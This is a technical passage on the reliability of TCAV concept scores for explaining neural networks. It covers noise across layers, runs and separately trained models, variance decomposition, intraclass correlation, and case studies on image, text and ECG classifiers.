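In ResNet-50, agreement falls steadily with distance, to 0.244 with SignalCAV, which means that scores differ from the reference by 0.756 on average. Weak effects at the earlier layer could not explain this, because a score of 0.5 differs from the reference by at most 0.5. For the mean to reach 0.756, more than half the comparisons must differ by over 0.5, which puts the two scores on opposite sides of 0.5. "Striped", the only concept in this test, must therefore have changed direction for most of the animal classes.

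Aslam and colleagues suggest that a difference of averages may be a poorer estimate of the concept on a complex data set, and they recommend the SVM for ImageNet. They base both claims on a single concept and a few classes. Choosing whichever classifier gives higher agreement also makes that agreement weaker evidence, because the analyst has selected for it.

In DenseNet, the layer nearest the reference had an agreement of only 0.200 with it, while the next layer back agreed almost perfectly, so the nearest layer is not always the safest replacement. An agreement of 0.200 means the scores differed by 0.8 on average, so at least 60% of the comparisons must have changed direction. "Necktie", for people without blonde hair, scored 1.000 at both the reference and the nearest layer, so the reversals involve other concepts or classes.

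The researchers don't explain this reversal, but the network's design may be responsible. Each layer in a DenseNet block adds a few new features to those from earlier layers, which later layers can still use directly. A score computed from only a layer's new features measures only the part of the concept's influence that passes through them. That part can be negative even when the concept's overall influence is positive. DenseNet-121 also applies a ReLU after its last block, so the layer nearest the output is not linearly connected to it, unlike in the other two networks.

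### Perfect agreement at the end of the scale

Some of the values of 1.000, which look like the strongest results, follow from arithmetic. In ResNet-50 and Inception V3, the reference layer is the average-pooled output of the last convolutional block. The average of pooled activations equals the pooled average, so pooling the SignalCAV of the last block gives the SignalCAV of the reference layer. This is the linear case in which layer-consistent vectors exist. Both layers therefore have the same value of $w\cdot v$ and the same score, regardless of the images.

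The reported agreement between these two layers was 1.000 on CelebA, ISIC and ImageNet for both networks. It was 0.955 and 0.963 on SCDB, perhaps because the random images differed between the layers. Two sets of random images would give agreement as high as a real concept does, so the six perfect values are not evidence of what the network has learned.

Agreement is not guaranteed further from the output, but if every score is 0 or 1, the scores still contain little information because each concept provides only one comparison of signs. RoBERTa's perfect agreement at a given layer comes from only three concepts, "insult", "obscene" and "neutral". If the signs were random, all three would match one time in eight. Repeating the comparison at five layers adds less evidence than it seems to, because the layers are closely connected and the concept examples are the same throughout.

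A score can also be stable for the wrong reason. For people without blonde hair, "necktie" scored 1.000 with SignalCAV at every layer of all three image networks. In CelebA, about 99% of blonde people wear no necktie, so the average difference between people with and without neckties includes hair colour, and probably many other features. A network that relied on hair colour and ignored neckties could produce the same scores. Pahde and colleagues prove that SignalCAV averages out noise unrelated to the concept label, but their proof does not cover features that tend to occur with the concept.

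Because TCAV counts only signs, two layers can agree perfectly even if the derivative is ten times larger at one than at the other. Schnoor and colleagues propose a smoother score that partly addresses this. They divide each input's derivative by its standard deviation over retrained CAVs and convert the result $t$ to $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A derivative with $t=0.1$ then contributes 0.54 and one with $t=3$ contributes 0.999, whereas TCAV counts both as 1.

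The smoother score would show whether a row of ones depends on signs that could easily have been the opposite. But it measures certainty about the sign rather than the strength of the effect. With more training examples the standard deviation shrinks, so even a weak effect eventually scores close to 0 or 1.

Random CAVs provide a simple control for the agreement score. For each set of random images, the analyst trains one CAV at each layer and compares the two scores. The scores are compared before any averaging, because averages over many runs would be close to 0.5 at both layers and agree automatically. If the random CAVs agree as well as the concept's do, the agreement comes from the connection between the layers or from the shared images, not from the concept.

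## Separating real differences between layers from estimation noise

TCAV scores vary across layers partly because the layers really differ and partly because each layer's score has run-to-run error. An analyst who has trained several CAVs at each layer can estimate how much of the variation comes from this error and subtract it.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose the analyst trains $r$ CAVs at each of $n$ layers and averages their scores. The average at layer $l$ is $\theta_l+e_l$, where $\theta_l$ is the score that endless retraining would give and $e_l$ is the remaining error. If single runs have variance $\sigma_R^2$, the error has variance $\sigma_R^2/r$. If the errors at different layers are also independent, the sample variance $S^2$ of the layer averages, with divisor $n-1$, has the expected value

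$$E[S^2]=\sigma_L^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{r}$$

Here $\sigma_L^2$ is the sample variance of the true values $\theta_l$. With the divisor $n$, both terms shrink by the factor $(n-1)/n$.

If the scores in the example table were averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, noise would contribute $0.15^2/10=0.00225$ to the variance of every concept.

| Concept | Sample variance | Noise | Remainder | Corrected SD |
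|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.00333 | 0.00225 | 0.00108 | 0.033 |
| dotted | 0.00333 | 0.00225 | 0.00108 | 0.033 |
| zigzagged | 0 | 0.00225 | −0.00225 | none |
| blotchy | 0.03333 | 0.00225 | 0.03108 | 0.176 |

Estimation noise accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the "striped" scores across layers, but only 7% of the variance in the "blotchy" scores. Correcting for this noise cuts the SD of "striped" from 0.058 to 0.033 but hardly changes that of "blotchy", which was 0.183.

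A variance cannot be negative, so an analyst would report the remainder for "zigzagged" as zero. But it is better to keep negative values when averaging remainders over many concepts. Noise makes some remainders too low and others too high, so replacing only the negative ones with zero would bias the average upwards.

The ratio of the sample variance to the noise gives a test of whether the layers differ at all. With four layers and ten runs, it must exceed about 2.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The ratio is 14.8 for "blotchy" and 1.5 for "striped". Identical layers would produce a ratio of 1.5 or higher nearly a quarter of the time.

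The noise term is itself an estimate. If scores are normally distributed, forty runs, ten at each of four layers, would give it a 95% interval of roughly 0.0015 to 0.0038. The upper end exceeds the whole variance of the scores for "striped", so these data could not establish that those scores really differ between layers.

The noise can also differ between layers. In a small network for tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that both the CAVs and the scores were noisier at some layers than at others. The formula still holds if the analyst replaces $\sigma_R^2$ with the average of the layers' run variances.

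### Layers that share random examples

Analysts often use the same random images at every layer. As with shared zebra photographs, this makes the layers' errors correlated, and the spread does not show the part they have in common. If $\bar v$ is the average run variance of the layers and $\bar c$ is the average covariance between pairs of layers, the noise term becomes

$$\frac{\bar v-\bar c}{r}$$

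With a correlation of 0.5 between layers, the noise in the example falls from 0.00225 to 0.00113, which is about a third of the variance of "striped". Subtracting the full 0.00225 would remove some of the real difference. The analyst can estimate $\bar c$ by matching scores from the same run, so individual runs are worth saving as well as averages.

Using the same random examples at every layer makes comparisons between layers more precise, just as measuring each patient before and after treatment does in a drug trial. It does not make the score at any one layer more accurate.

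If every run uses the same concept images, averaging cannot remove the error they introduce. Thirty unrepresentative photographs of stripes would affect every run, perhaps more at one layer than at another, and an analyst using the formula would mistake the resulting gap between layers for a real difference. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets generally gave more stable CAVs. If the analyst draws new concept examples for each run, this error shows up in the run variance.

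### More random examples per CAV

An analyst can reduce the noise by using more random examples for each CAV or by training more CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau studied the first option mathematically. They kept the concept examples fixed, let the number of random examples $N$ grow, and measured a CAV's variability as the sum of its components' variances.

The result is easiest to derive for SignalCAV, the difference between the average concept activation and the average random activation. The concept average is fixed and the random average is a mean of $N$ independent draws, so the variance of the CAV is the variance of one draw divided by $N$. For CAVs from logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the same $1/N$ rate holds when $N$ is large. Their proof assumes that random activations surround the concept's average in every direction and that the CAV converges to a limit. The derivative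 along a CAV is a linear function of the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$.

The TCAV score behaves differently because it counts signs. Suppose that the derivative for one zebra has a true value of $\mu$ and an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$. If the error is normal, the probability of a positive sign is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\mu=\sigma/10$, this probability is 0.62 with 10 random examples, 0.84 with 100 and 0.98 with 400, so the sign gradually settles. For $\mu=0$, it is 0.5 for every $N$. The derivative gets closer and closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin toss.

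Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs with a derivative at or near zero borderline points. Suppose 10 of 50 zebras are borderline. The score would have a standard deviation of 0.03 if their signs changed independently, and 0.10 if they all changed together. Some dependence is likely because all 50 derivatives use the same CAV. For this reason, Schnoor and colleagues warn against treating the inputs as independent when estimating the error of a class score.

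Wenkmann and Garreau conclude from this argument that the variance of a score can level off however large $N$ becomes. They support this conclusion with intuition and experiments rather than a theorem. But a permanent plateau requires a fixed share of inputs whose derivatives tend to exactly zero. If the derivatives are instead spread smoothly around zero, the range in which noise can change a sign narrows as $N$ grows, and fewer inputs lie inside it. The variance would then keep falling, though perhaps too slowly to notice in an experiment.

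### Experiments on four kinds of data

Wenkmann and Garreau tested their results on images, tables, text, and images paired with text. The image tests used texture concepts such as "striped" in ResNet-50 and other classifiers. For tables, they trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they used a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For images paired with text, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, with zebra pictures and a caption describing a zebra. They also tested newer models, SmolLM2 for text and LLaVA-1.5 for images with text.

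In one experiment, 50 CAVs were trained for each value of $N$ from 10 to 300 and the variance between them was computed, with the procedure repeated ten times. The reported CAV variability fell approximately as $1/N$ throughout, but the variance of the scores stayed roughly constant in most settings.

The curves they fitted to the results are less uniform. Each has the form $a/N+b$, where $b$ is the variance that remains however many examples are used. The table below shows how many times smaller the variance on these curves is at $N=300$ than at $N=10$, for both the CAV and the score. A pure $1/N$ decline would give 30.

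| Model and layer | Logistic regression | SVM | SignalCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, earlier layer | 6.9 / 3.6 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 21 / 9.8 |
| ResNet-50, later layer | 7.5 / 10 | 1.4 / 1.9 | 30 / 17 |
| BERT, earlier layer | 3.9 / 4.8 | 2.2 / 8.0 | 30 / 20 |
| BERT, later layer | 4.8 / 2.3 | 1.9 / 1.6 | 30 / 30 |

The variance of the scores fell by a factor of 10 to 30 with SignalCAV. With the SVM, it usually fell by less than half, and the CAVs themselves hardly became more stable, so borderline inputs are probably not the main cause of the SVM's plateau. The curves summarize noisy measurements, so small differences between the cells mean little, but the contrast between SignalCAV and the SVM is large at all four layers. Aslam and colleagues also found less run-to-run variation with SignalCAV than with the SVM.

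The floors also differ greatly between kinds of data. For CLIP with logistic regression, the variance of the scores fell roughly tenfold. For the income network with the SVM, the fitted floors lie between 0.05 and 0.10, or a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31 in the score. An analyst who trained a single CAV for the income network could easily get the direction of a concept wrong, even with a very large random set.

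### Averaging several runs

Averaging $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$, whether or not the variance of single scores levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau checked this on images by splitting 2,000 random examples into different numbers of equal subsets and training one CAV on each. The variance of the average score fell as the number of subsets rose, even though each CAV was trained on fewer examples.

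Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend training one CAV on as many random examples as possible if the goal is a stable direction, for example to steer a model's behaviour. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging several runs of modest size. In their tests, doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long.

The weakness of this advice is that splitting the data changes the expected score as well as its variance. A CAV trained on fewer examples is noisier, so more of its derivatives have the wrong sign and the score moves towards 0.5. Averaging more runs of the same size makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this shift away from the score that a perfectly estimated CAV would give.

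### A smooth score in place of a count

Schnoor and colleagues argue for training one CAV on all the data and changing the score instead. Their method, α-TCAV, is a general form of the smoother score from the previous section. With $t_i$ again the derivative for input $i$ divided by its standard deviation, the score for $m$ inputs is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi(\kappa t_i)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the function rises at zero. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary count, and a $\kappa$ near zero gives every concept a score of 0.5. A borderline input now contributes about 0.5 each time instead of switching between 0 and 1.

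One of the two recommended values of $\kappa$ is 1, which makes each term the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the observed derivative. This interpretation assumes normally distributed errors and no prior reason to favour any value of the true derivative.

The other value, $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives the same expected score as averaging $s$ runs on equal parts of the data. Let $t$ be the derivative given by the CAV trained on all the data, in units of that CAV's error. A CAV trained on one part gives $t$ plus extra noise with variance $s-1$, so its derivative is positive with probability $\Phi(t/\sqrt{s-1})$. The average over $s$ runs estimates this probability from $s$ signs, whereas the smooth score calculates it directly.

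Removing the randomness of those $s$ signs cannot increase the variance. Schnoor and colleagues prove this for single inputs and for whole classes, accounting for the CAV that all the inputs share. For a neutral concept, the variance is a third lower when $s=2$ and about 36% lower when $s$ is large. The proof assumes that the errors are normal and of known size, and that the CAV from all the data equals the average of the CAVs from the parts. SignalCAV meets the last condition if the parts are equal. Its error is also easy to estimate, because its covariance is the sum, over the sets of activations, of each set's covariance divided by its size.

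The method was tested on bird photographs, using ResNet-18 features with a classifier trained on top. Ten visual attributes were scored for ten bird classes from 40, 160 or 400 examples, with the CAVs retrained 250 times in each setting. The multi-run method split the examples into five parts. The smooth score with the matching $\kappa$ had the lowest variance at every sample size and closely followed the average of the multi-run score. The ordinary count from one CAV varied most.

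The variance of every score, including the ordinary count, fell as the number of examples grew, although more slowly than $1/N$. The CAVs were differences of averages, so this agrees with the SignalCAV column above and is further evidence against a universal plateau. Smoothing hardly changed the order of the concepts. The rank correlation between each smooth score and the method it resembles was close to 1.

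Smoothing cannot correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. As with neckties and hair colour in CelebA, a CAV for an attribute can partly represent the bird species in which that attribute is common. The researchers compared the scores with two reference CAVs, one based on all the reference examples and one based on differences within species. The sharper score, with $\kappa=1$, matched the first reference particularly well, but the smoother score generally matched the second better. For some smooth scores, more data even slightly increased the error against the second reference, because it reduced the estimated uncertainty about a direction that was still off.

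### How to spend a fixed budget

The two groups disagree partly about what counts as a good score. Wenkmann and Garreau try to minimise variance, while Schnoor and colleagues also consider how far the expected score lies from the true sign. The following table applies the formulas of Schnoor and colleagues to one input, with the training data either all used for one CAV or split between ten. In the first case, the true derivative is positive and twice the error of the CAV trained on all the data. In the second, the true derivative is zero.

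| Score | Mean, positive effect | SD | Mean, no effect | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one CAV, count | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ten CAVs, average count | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| one CAV, smooth, $\kappa=1$ | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| one CAV, smooth, $\kappa=1/3$ | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Splitting the budget helps a lot when the concept has no effect. When the effect is clear, splitting barely reduces the variation and lowers the mean from 0.98 to 0.74. The smooth score with $\kappa=1$ is a compromise. With $\kappa=1/3$, it improves on the ten runs in both cases but doesn't remove their bias.

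This bias affects comparisons between layers. Suppose a second layer has the same true sign for this input, but its CAV is twice as noisy. With ten runs, the expected score is 0.74 at the first layer and 0.62 at the second. An analyst using the formula for subtracting noise would mistake this gap for a real difference between layers, because it persists however many runs they average. The smooth score has the same problem, because it also moves towards 0.5 when a CAV is uncertain.

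One way to check a gap between layers is to repeat the comparison with more random examples in each run. If the gap shrinks, at least part of it came from noisy CAVs. A study of cross-layer consistency should therefore use runs large enough that the average score has stopped changing. It should also use several runs, because a single CAV, however well estimated, gives only one score, and calculating the noise directly requires repeated scores. With only one CAV, an analyst could still approximate the noise by resampling the examples.

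### Intraclass correlation

So far the calculation has treated one concept at a time. When a study covers many concepts, the intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the noise with the differences between them:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}$$

The variance between concepts measures stable differences between them, and the run variance measures how much repeated scores of the same concept vary. An ICC near 1 means one measurement is enough to tell the concepts apart. At layer 1 of the example table, the variance between the four concepts is 0.117. With a run variance of 0.0225, the ICC is 0.84 for a single run and 0.98 for an average of ten.

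The ICC depends on which concepts the analyst tests. If the four scores were 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, the same noise would give an ICC of only 0.03 for a single run. A low ICC can therefore mean that the scores are noisy or that the concepts are similarly important.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* applies the ICC to automatic descriptions of features in language models. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate components. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, and another tests how well the description fits. Researchers use the scores to compare autoencoder designs, which makes sense only if the scores depend mainly on the features.

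The study covers two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features in each condition. It varies the collection of texts (four), the random draw of example texts (five), the model that writes the description (two), the wording (an original and three paraphrases) and the autoencoder design (three). Of the four scores, "simulation" is the correlation between a feature's real activations and those predicted from the description. "Detection" measures how well the description distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. "Fuzzing" does the same for marked words within a text, and "purity" measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept.

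Paraphrasing the description changed the simulation scores little, with an ICC of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus. With new random draws, the ICC was −0.02 for Pythia and −0.05 for Apertus. For one feature, five draws led to almost identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

A ratio of variances cannot be negative, but its estimate can. With $k$ measurements per feature, the usual formula for repeated random draws is

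$$\text{ICC}=\frac{M_B-M_W}{M_B+(k-1)M_W}$$

where $M_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' averages and $M_W$ is the average variance within a feature. The study interprets negative values as rankings less consistent than chance. The published averages suggest a different explanation, at least for Pythia. Its mean simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Such a shift increases the variance within every feature but not the variance between their averages, so it can make the ICC negative.

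If one removes these shifts, stable differences between features make up roughly 12% of the remaining variance, judging from the published means and standard deviations. The scores are still unreliable, but the features' order is slightly more consistent than expected by chance. TCAV runs can have the same problem if all the concepts share a random set that raises or lowers their scores together.

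### Variance components

A variance-components model extends the decomposition to several sources of variation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes each score as an overall mean plus separate contributions from the feature, the texts, the draw, the describing model and the autoencoder design. It estimates the variance of each contribution by restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method that accounts for the means being estimates too. The results also include the wording as a source. The table gives each source's percentage of the variance, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

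| Score | Texts | Draw | Describing model | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The choice of autoencoder, which the scores are supposed to evaluate, never accounts for more than 15%. A researcher comparing two designs with one set of texts and one draw could easily mistake the effect of the draw for a difference in quality.

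The exact percentages are less certain. They add up to about 100 without the variance between features, so they are shares of the variation from these five sources only. The study also compares only two describing models. For normally distributed data, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from two values runs from a fifth of the estimate to about 1,000 times the estimate. The study's interval of 4% to 7% for the describing model's share of the simulation variance in Pythia is therefore far too narrow to apply to describing models in general.

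Scores can also differ between sets of texts for a good reason, since a feature may respond to computer code but not to encyclopedia articles. The study makes this point, but its model has no term for feature-specific changes in score between sets of texts, and the equivalent term is the most important one for TCAV.

### Concepts, layers and runs together

For TCAV scores of one class, let $s_{clr}$ be the score of concept $c$ at layer $l$ in run $r$. If every combination of concept and layer has its own random examples, a suitable model is

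$$s_{clr}=\mu+C_c+L_l+(CL)_{cl}+e_{clr}$$

$C_c$ is how far a concept's average lies from the overall mean, and $L_l$ is a shift shared by all concepts at a layer. The interaction $(CL)_{cl}$ is the change between layers that is specific to a concept, such as the rise of "blotchy". The last term is run-to-run noise. Repeated runs are essential because the interaction can't be separated from the noise with only one run per combination of concept and layer.

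Applying this model to the example table, again with ten runs and a run SD of 0.15, gives the following variances:

| Source | Variance | Share for one run | Share for an average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| concept | 0.0790 | 72% | 88% |
| layer | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| concept by layer | 0.0083 | 8% | 9% |
| run | 0.0225, or 0.00225 for ten | 20% | 3% |

The calculation removes each layer's average shift and each concept's mean, then takes the variance of what is left. That variance is 0.0106, and subtracting the noise variance of 0.00225 leaves 0.0083 for the interaction. The estimate for the layer term is slightly negative, so the table shows it as zero.

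The 88% is an intraclass correlation (ICC) in which the layers take the place of repeated measurements. It means that most of the variation in the averaged scores comes from stable differences between concepts. It does not show that "blotchy" alone accounts for 59% of the interaction before the noise correction. It also depends on how the analyst defines the concepts. Reversing "dotted", so that its scores become those of "striped", lowers the 88% to 78% because the concepts' averages are then closer together. Such a reversal does not change the separate variance for each concept, which should be reported alongside the ICC.

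If all the concepts and layers share the same random examples within a run, the statistical model also needs a term for the run and terms for how the run's effect differs between concepts and between layers. Without these terms, the analysis would count a shared shift as many independent errors and overstate the evidence. Studies that also retrain the network can add the trained network as another source of variation.

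## Comparing scores across separately trained models

To learn whether "striped" matters to zebra classifiers in general, an analyst has to score several networks. These can share one architecture and differ only in the random seed, or they can have different architectures, such as a ResNet and a DenseNet. Changing the seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples, so any disagreement between the scores comes from randomness in training. Networks with different architectures also differ in the number of layers and how they connect, so their scores can disagree for many more reasons.

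### Copies of one architecture

Copies have the same layers in the same order, so it is natural to compare layer 3 with layer 3. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, tested this on ten copies of a ten-layer image network. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the layer of another copy with the most similar activations. Their similarity measure is centred kernel alignment:

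$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per image and the column means subtracted, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The measure is high when the same pairs of images have similar activations in both layers. It identified the layer in the same position 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15% for older measures based on canonical correlation. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same result for five copies of ResNet-18.

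Matching layers don't have matching coordinates. The twelfth activation in one copy has no special relation to the twelfth in another, so an analyst cannot compare the CAVs themselves. The scores can still be comparable. Suppose that the second copy's activations are $a'=Aa$ for some invertible matrix $A$, and that its next layer undoes the change. SignalCAV, as a difference of averages, becomes $v'=Av$, and the gradient becomes $(A^\top)^{-1}\nabla h$, so

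$$(A^\top)^{-1}\nabla h\cdot Av=\nabla h\cdot v$$

Every derivative is the same, so the TCAV score is too. With an SVM, two networks with identical outputs can get different scores, because an SVM separates the two sets of examples at the widest gap, and rescaling one activation can change which gap is widest.

### Layers of different architectures

Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) point out in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* that neither a layer's number nor the shape of its output identifies its counterpart in a model with a different architecture, because the layer's activations depend on all the trained computation before it.

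The usual substitute is relative depth. If a network has $L$ layers numbered from 0, layer $l$ has relative depth

$$d=\frac{l}{L-1}$$

Layers in networks of different sizes can be matched by relative depth. Counting from 0, the middle layer is number 6 in a 13-layer network and number 24 in a 49-layer network. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) matches layers this way but warns that layers at equal relative depth need not perform the same computation. To compare whole curves, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) interpolates each model's values onto a shared grid of 50 depths.

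How well scores can be compared across models depends on the depth of the layer. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), five language models had a mean agreement of about 0.65 at the final layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle layers, on a scale where 0 is chance. Lin and colleagues found that relative depth explained only a limited part of the similarity between layers.

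Kornblith and colleagues found that the extra layers of a deeper network in effect sit between the layers of a shallower one, rather than after them, so one layer of a shallow network can correspond to several layers of a deep one. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) allow for this by letting each layer divide its match among several layers of the other network. With this method, early layers of language models matched early layers, and late layers matched late layers.

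The evidence for any particular matching is still weak. When Shah and Khosla used the matches to reconstruct one model's activations from another's, the correlation with the real activations was 0.558 for their best pair of models, but shuffling the layer matches only lowered it to 0.510. For the other five pairs, shuffling lowered the correlation by between 0.009 and 0.022. The method also has to match every layer, even if the other network has nothing like it.

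Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also introduces bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the highest similarity among many pairs rises with the number of pairs even when the networks are unrelated, so deeper networks look more alike. The bias is severe when comparing whether a concept's effect is positive or negative. If that sign were random at three layers in each of two networks, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the nine layer pairs agreed. An analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the pairs from the activations before computing any scores, or measure it by running the same search with random CAVs.

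Comparing the direction of a concept's effect requires the least matching between networks. An analyst can check whether the score for "striped" is above each network's own null score at most of its layers. Comparing the rank order of a fixed set of concepts is also fairly safe, because the order doesn't change if one architecture pulls all the scores towards 0.5. Comparing the scores themselves requires matched depths and CAVs of similar precision, since noisier CAVs give scores nearer 0.5. The layer just before the output is easy to match across classifiers, but a single CAV there often scores exactly 0 or 1, which leaves only the direction to compare.

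### One number for layers and models

Pooling the scores from several layers and models into one coefficient of variation hides which of them varies. The invented scores below are for one concept at three layers of three models:

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| layers differ | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 |
| models differ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
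| pattern differs | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 |

All three cases have a mean of 0.6, an SD of 0.245 and a CV of 0.41. In the top row, retraining doesn't change the scores, and the concept loses influence with depth. In the middle row, each model has the same score at every layer, but the concept favours the class in some models and not in others. In the bottom row, every layer and every model averages 0.6, but the pattern over depth differs between models. The variance of 0.06 comes entirely from the layers in the top row, the models in the middle row, and the interaction between them in the bottom row. A variance-components model with a term for each would separate the three cases.

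*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) shows why it is useful to measure variation between trained models separately from variation between runs of the explanation method. The study explained predictions about students in online courses, using five separately trained copies of a network and, for one copy, five runs of the explanation method. The copies performed equally well, but importance scores varied much more between copies than between runs, and extra runs on one copy would not have revealed this.

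### Five copies of a heart-rhythm network

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of check on TCAV scores. Their network, AFNet, detects atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of an electrocardiogram. They used 84 recordings of about a day each and tested the network on patients who were not in the training data.

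The researchers took three concepts from the recordings' annotations: irregular timing between beats, abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm. They scored each concept after the second, third and fourth of the network's four main blocks, which gave nine combinations of concept and depth. For each combination, they trained 200 CAVs, each on a new sample of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, and 200 null CAVs on randomly labelled windows. In the original copy of the network, eight of the nine scores differed significantly from the null score.

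Irregular timing is part of what defines AF, so a CAV for irregular timing might just separate AF from other rhythms. To control for this, the researchers retrained the CAVs using only windows without AF. Six results stayed the same. At the last depth, irregular timing switched from counting against AF to favouring it, and ectopic beats gained a significant positive effect. Distance to a rhythm change was no longer significant at the middle depth. Jennah and colleagues don't assume that the controlled results are more accurate, because new examples can also change what the CAV represents. The control also doesn't remove other influences, such as differences between patients.

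They then trained four more copies with the same data and settings but new seeds, and repeated the controlled analysis on each. The table shows how many of the five copies had a significant effect in each direction.

| Concept | Depth | Original copy | Copies for AF | Copies against AF | Not significant | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| irregular timing | early | for | 5 | 0 | 0 | replicates |
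| irregular timing | middle | against | 2 | 2 | 1 | reversal |
| irregular timing | last | for | 3 | 0 | 2 | inconclusive |
| ectopic beats | early | for | 5 | 0 | 0 | replicates |
| ectopic beats | middle | against | 3 | 2 | 0 | reversal |
| ectopic beats | last | for | 4 | 0 | 1 | inconclusive |
| rhythm change | early | for | 2 | 3 | 0 | reversal |
| rhythm change | middle | not significant | 0 | 4 | 1 | replicates |
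| rhythm change | last | against | 2 | 2 | 1 | reversal |

The published count is three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results. A replication requires a significant effect in the same direction in all five copies. A reversal requires only that the original copy and one other have significant effects in opposite directions. Under these definitions, the middle-depth result for rhythm change should be inconclusive because the original copy had no significant effect there, which leaves two strict replications among the nine combinations.

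The rule is deliberately asymmetric, since one dissenting copy is enough to report a reversal. The researchers treat a reversal as a warning rather than an estimate of how often reversals happen. If a concept had a significant effect in every copy and favoured AF in 90% of them, five copies would all agree only 59% of the time, and the rule would report a reversal the other 41%. All four reversals found here would remain if the rule required two dissenting copies, and two (ectopic beats at the middle depth and rhythm change at the early depth) would remain if it required three.

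The outcome also depends on which copy serves as the reference. If the original copy had been the one without a significant effect for irregular timing at the middle depth, that reversal would have been inconclusive. Applying Nicolson and colleagues' consistency score to copies instead of layers avoids this problem. Among the copies with significant effects, the score averages 0.60 over the nine combinations, compared with about 0.39 for random directions.

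An effect that is significant in one network may not hold in separately trained copies. At the last depth, the effect for rhythm change was significant at the 0.001 level in the original copy, both before and after the label control, but two other copies had significant effects in the opposite direction. Using 200 CAVs reduces resampling noise within one network but does not measure variation between copies. For example, if single runs have an SD of 0.15, an effect of 0.05 is more than three standard errors from zero with 200 concept CAVs and 200 null CAVs. But if the effect has a mean of 0.05 and an SD of 0.1 across copies, about 31% of copies will have a negative effect.

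Cross-layer consistency changed with the seed. In one retrained copy, each concept had the same significant direction at all three depths. In the original copy, all three concepts changed direction between depths. Two analysts who each had only one of these copies would have reached opposite conclusions about how consistent the explanation is.

The study covers only one architecture, one database and five seeds. Even when all five copies agree, the 95% confidence interval for the share of copies with that direction extends down to 48%. The reversals may also be small, because using 200 CAVs can make scores very close to the null score statistically significant, and the published comparison of copies reports only directions, not sizes. The study reports accuracy for just one model, so some copies may have disagreed because they were worse at the task. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the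 Training Randomness* (2026) uses a stricter design. It starts with 200 copies of a text classifier, keeps those with similar accuracy, and compares explanations only on texts that all the remaining copies label the same way.

### Rankings of architectures

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that saying one architecture has more stable explanations than another makes sense only for a named explanation method. They trained three architectures to classify chest X-rays, then used two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to make heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction before and after fine-tuning all the layers. They kept only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both stages.

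They mainly measured the pixel overlap between the highlighted regions at the two stages, using the Jaccard index. They also computed the correlation between the full maps.

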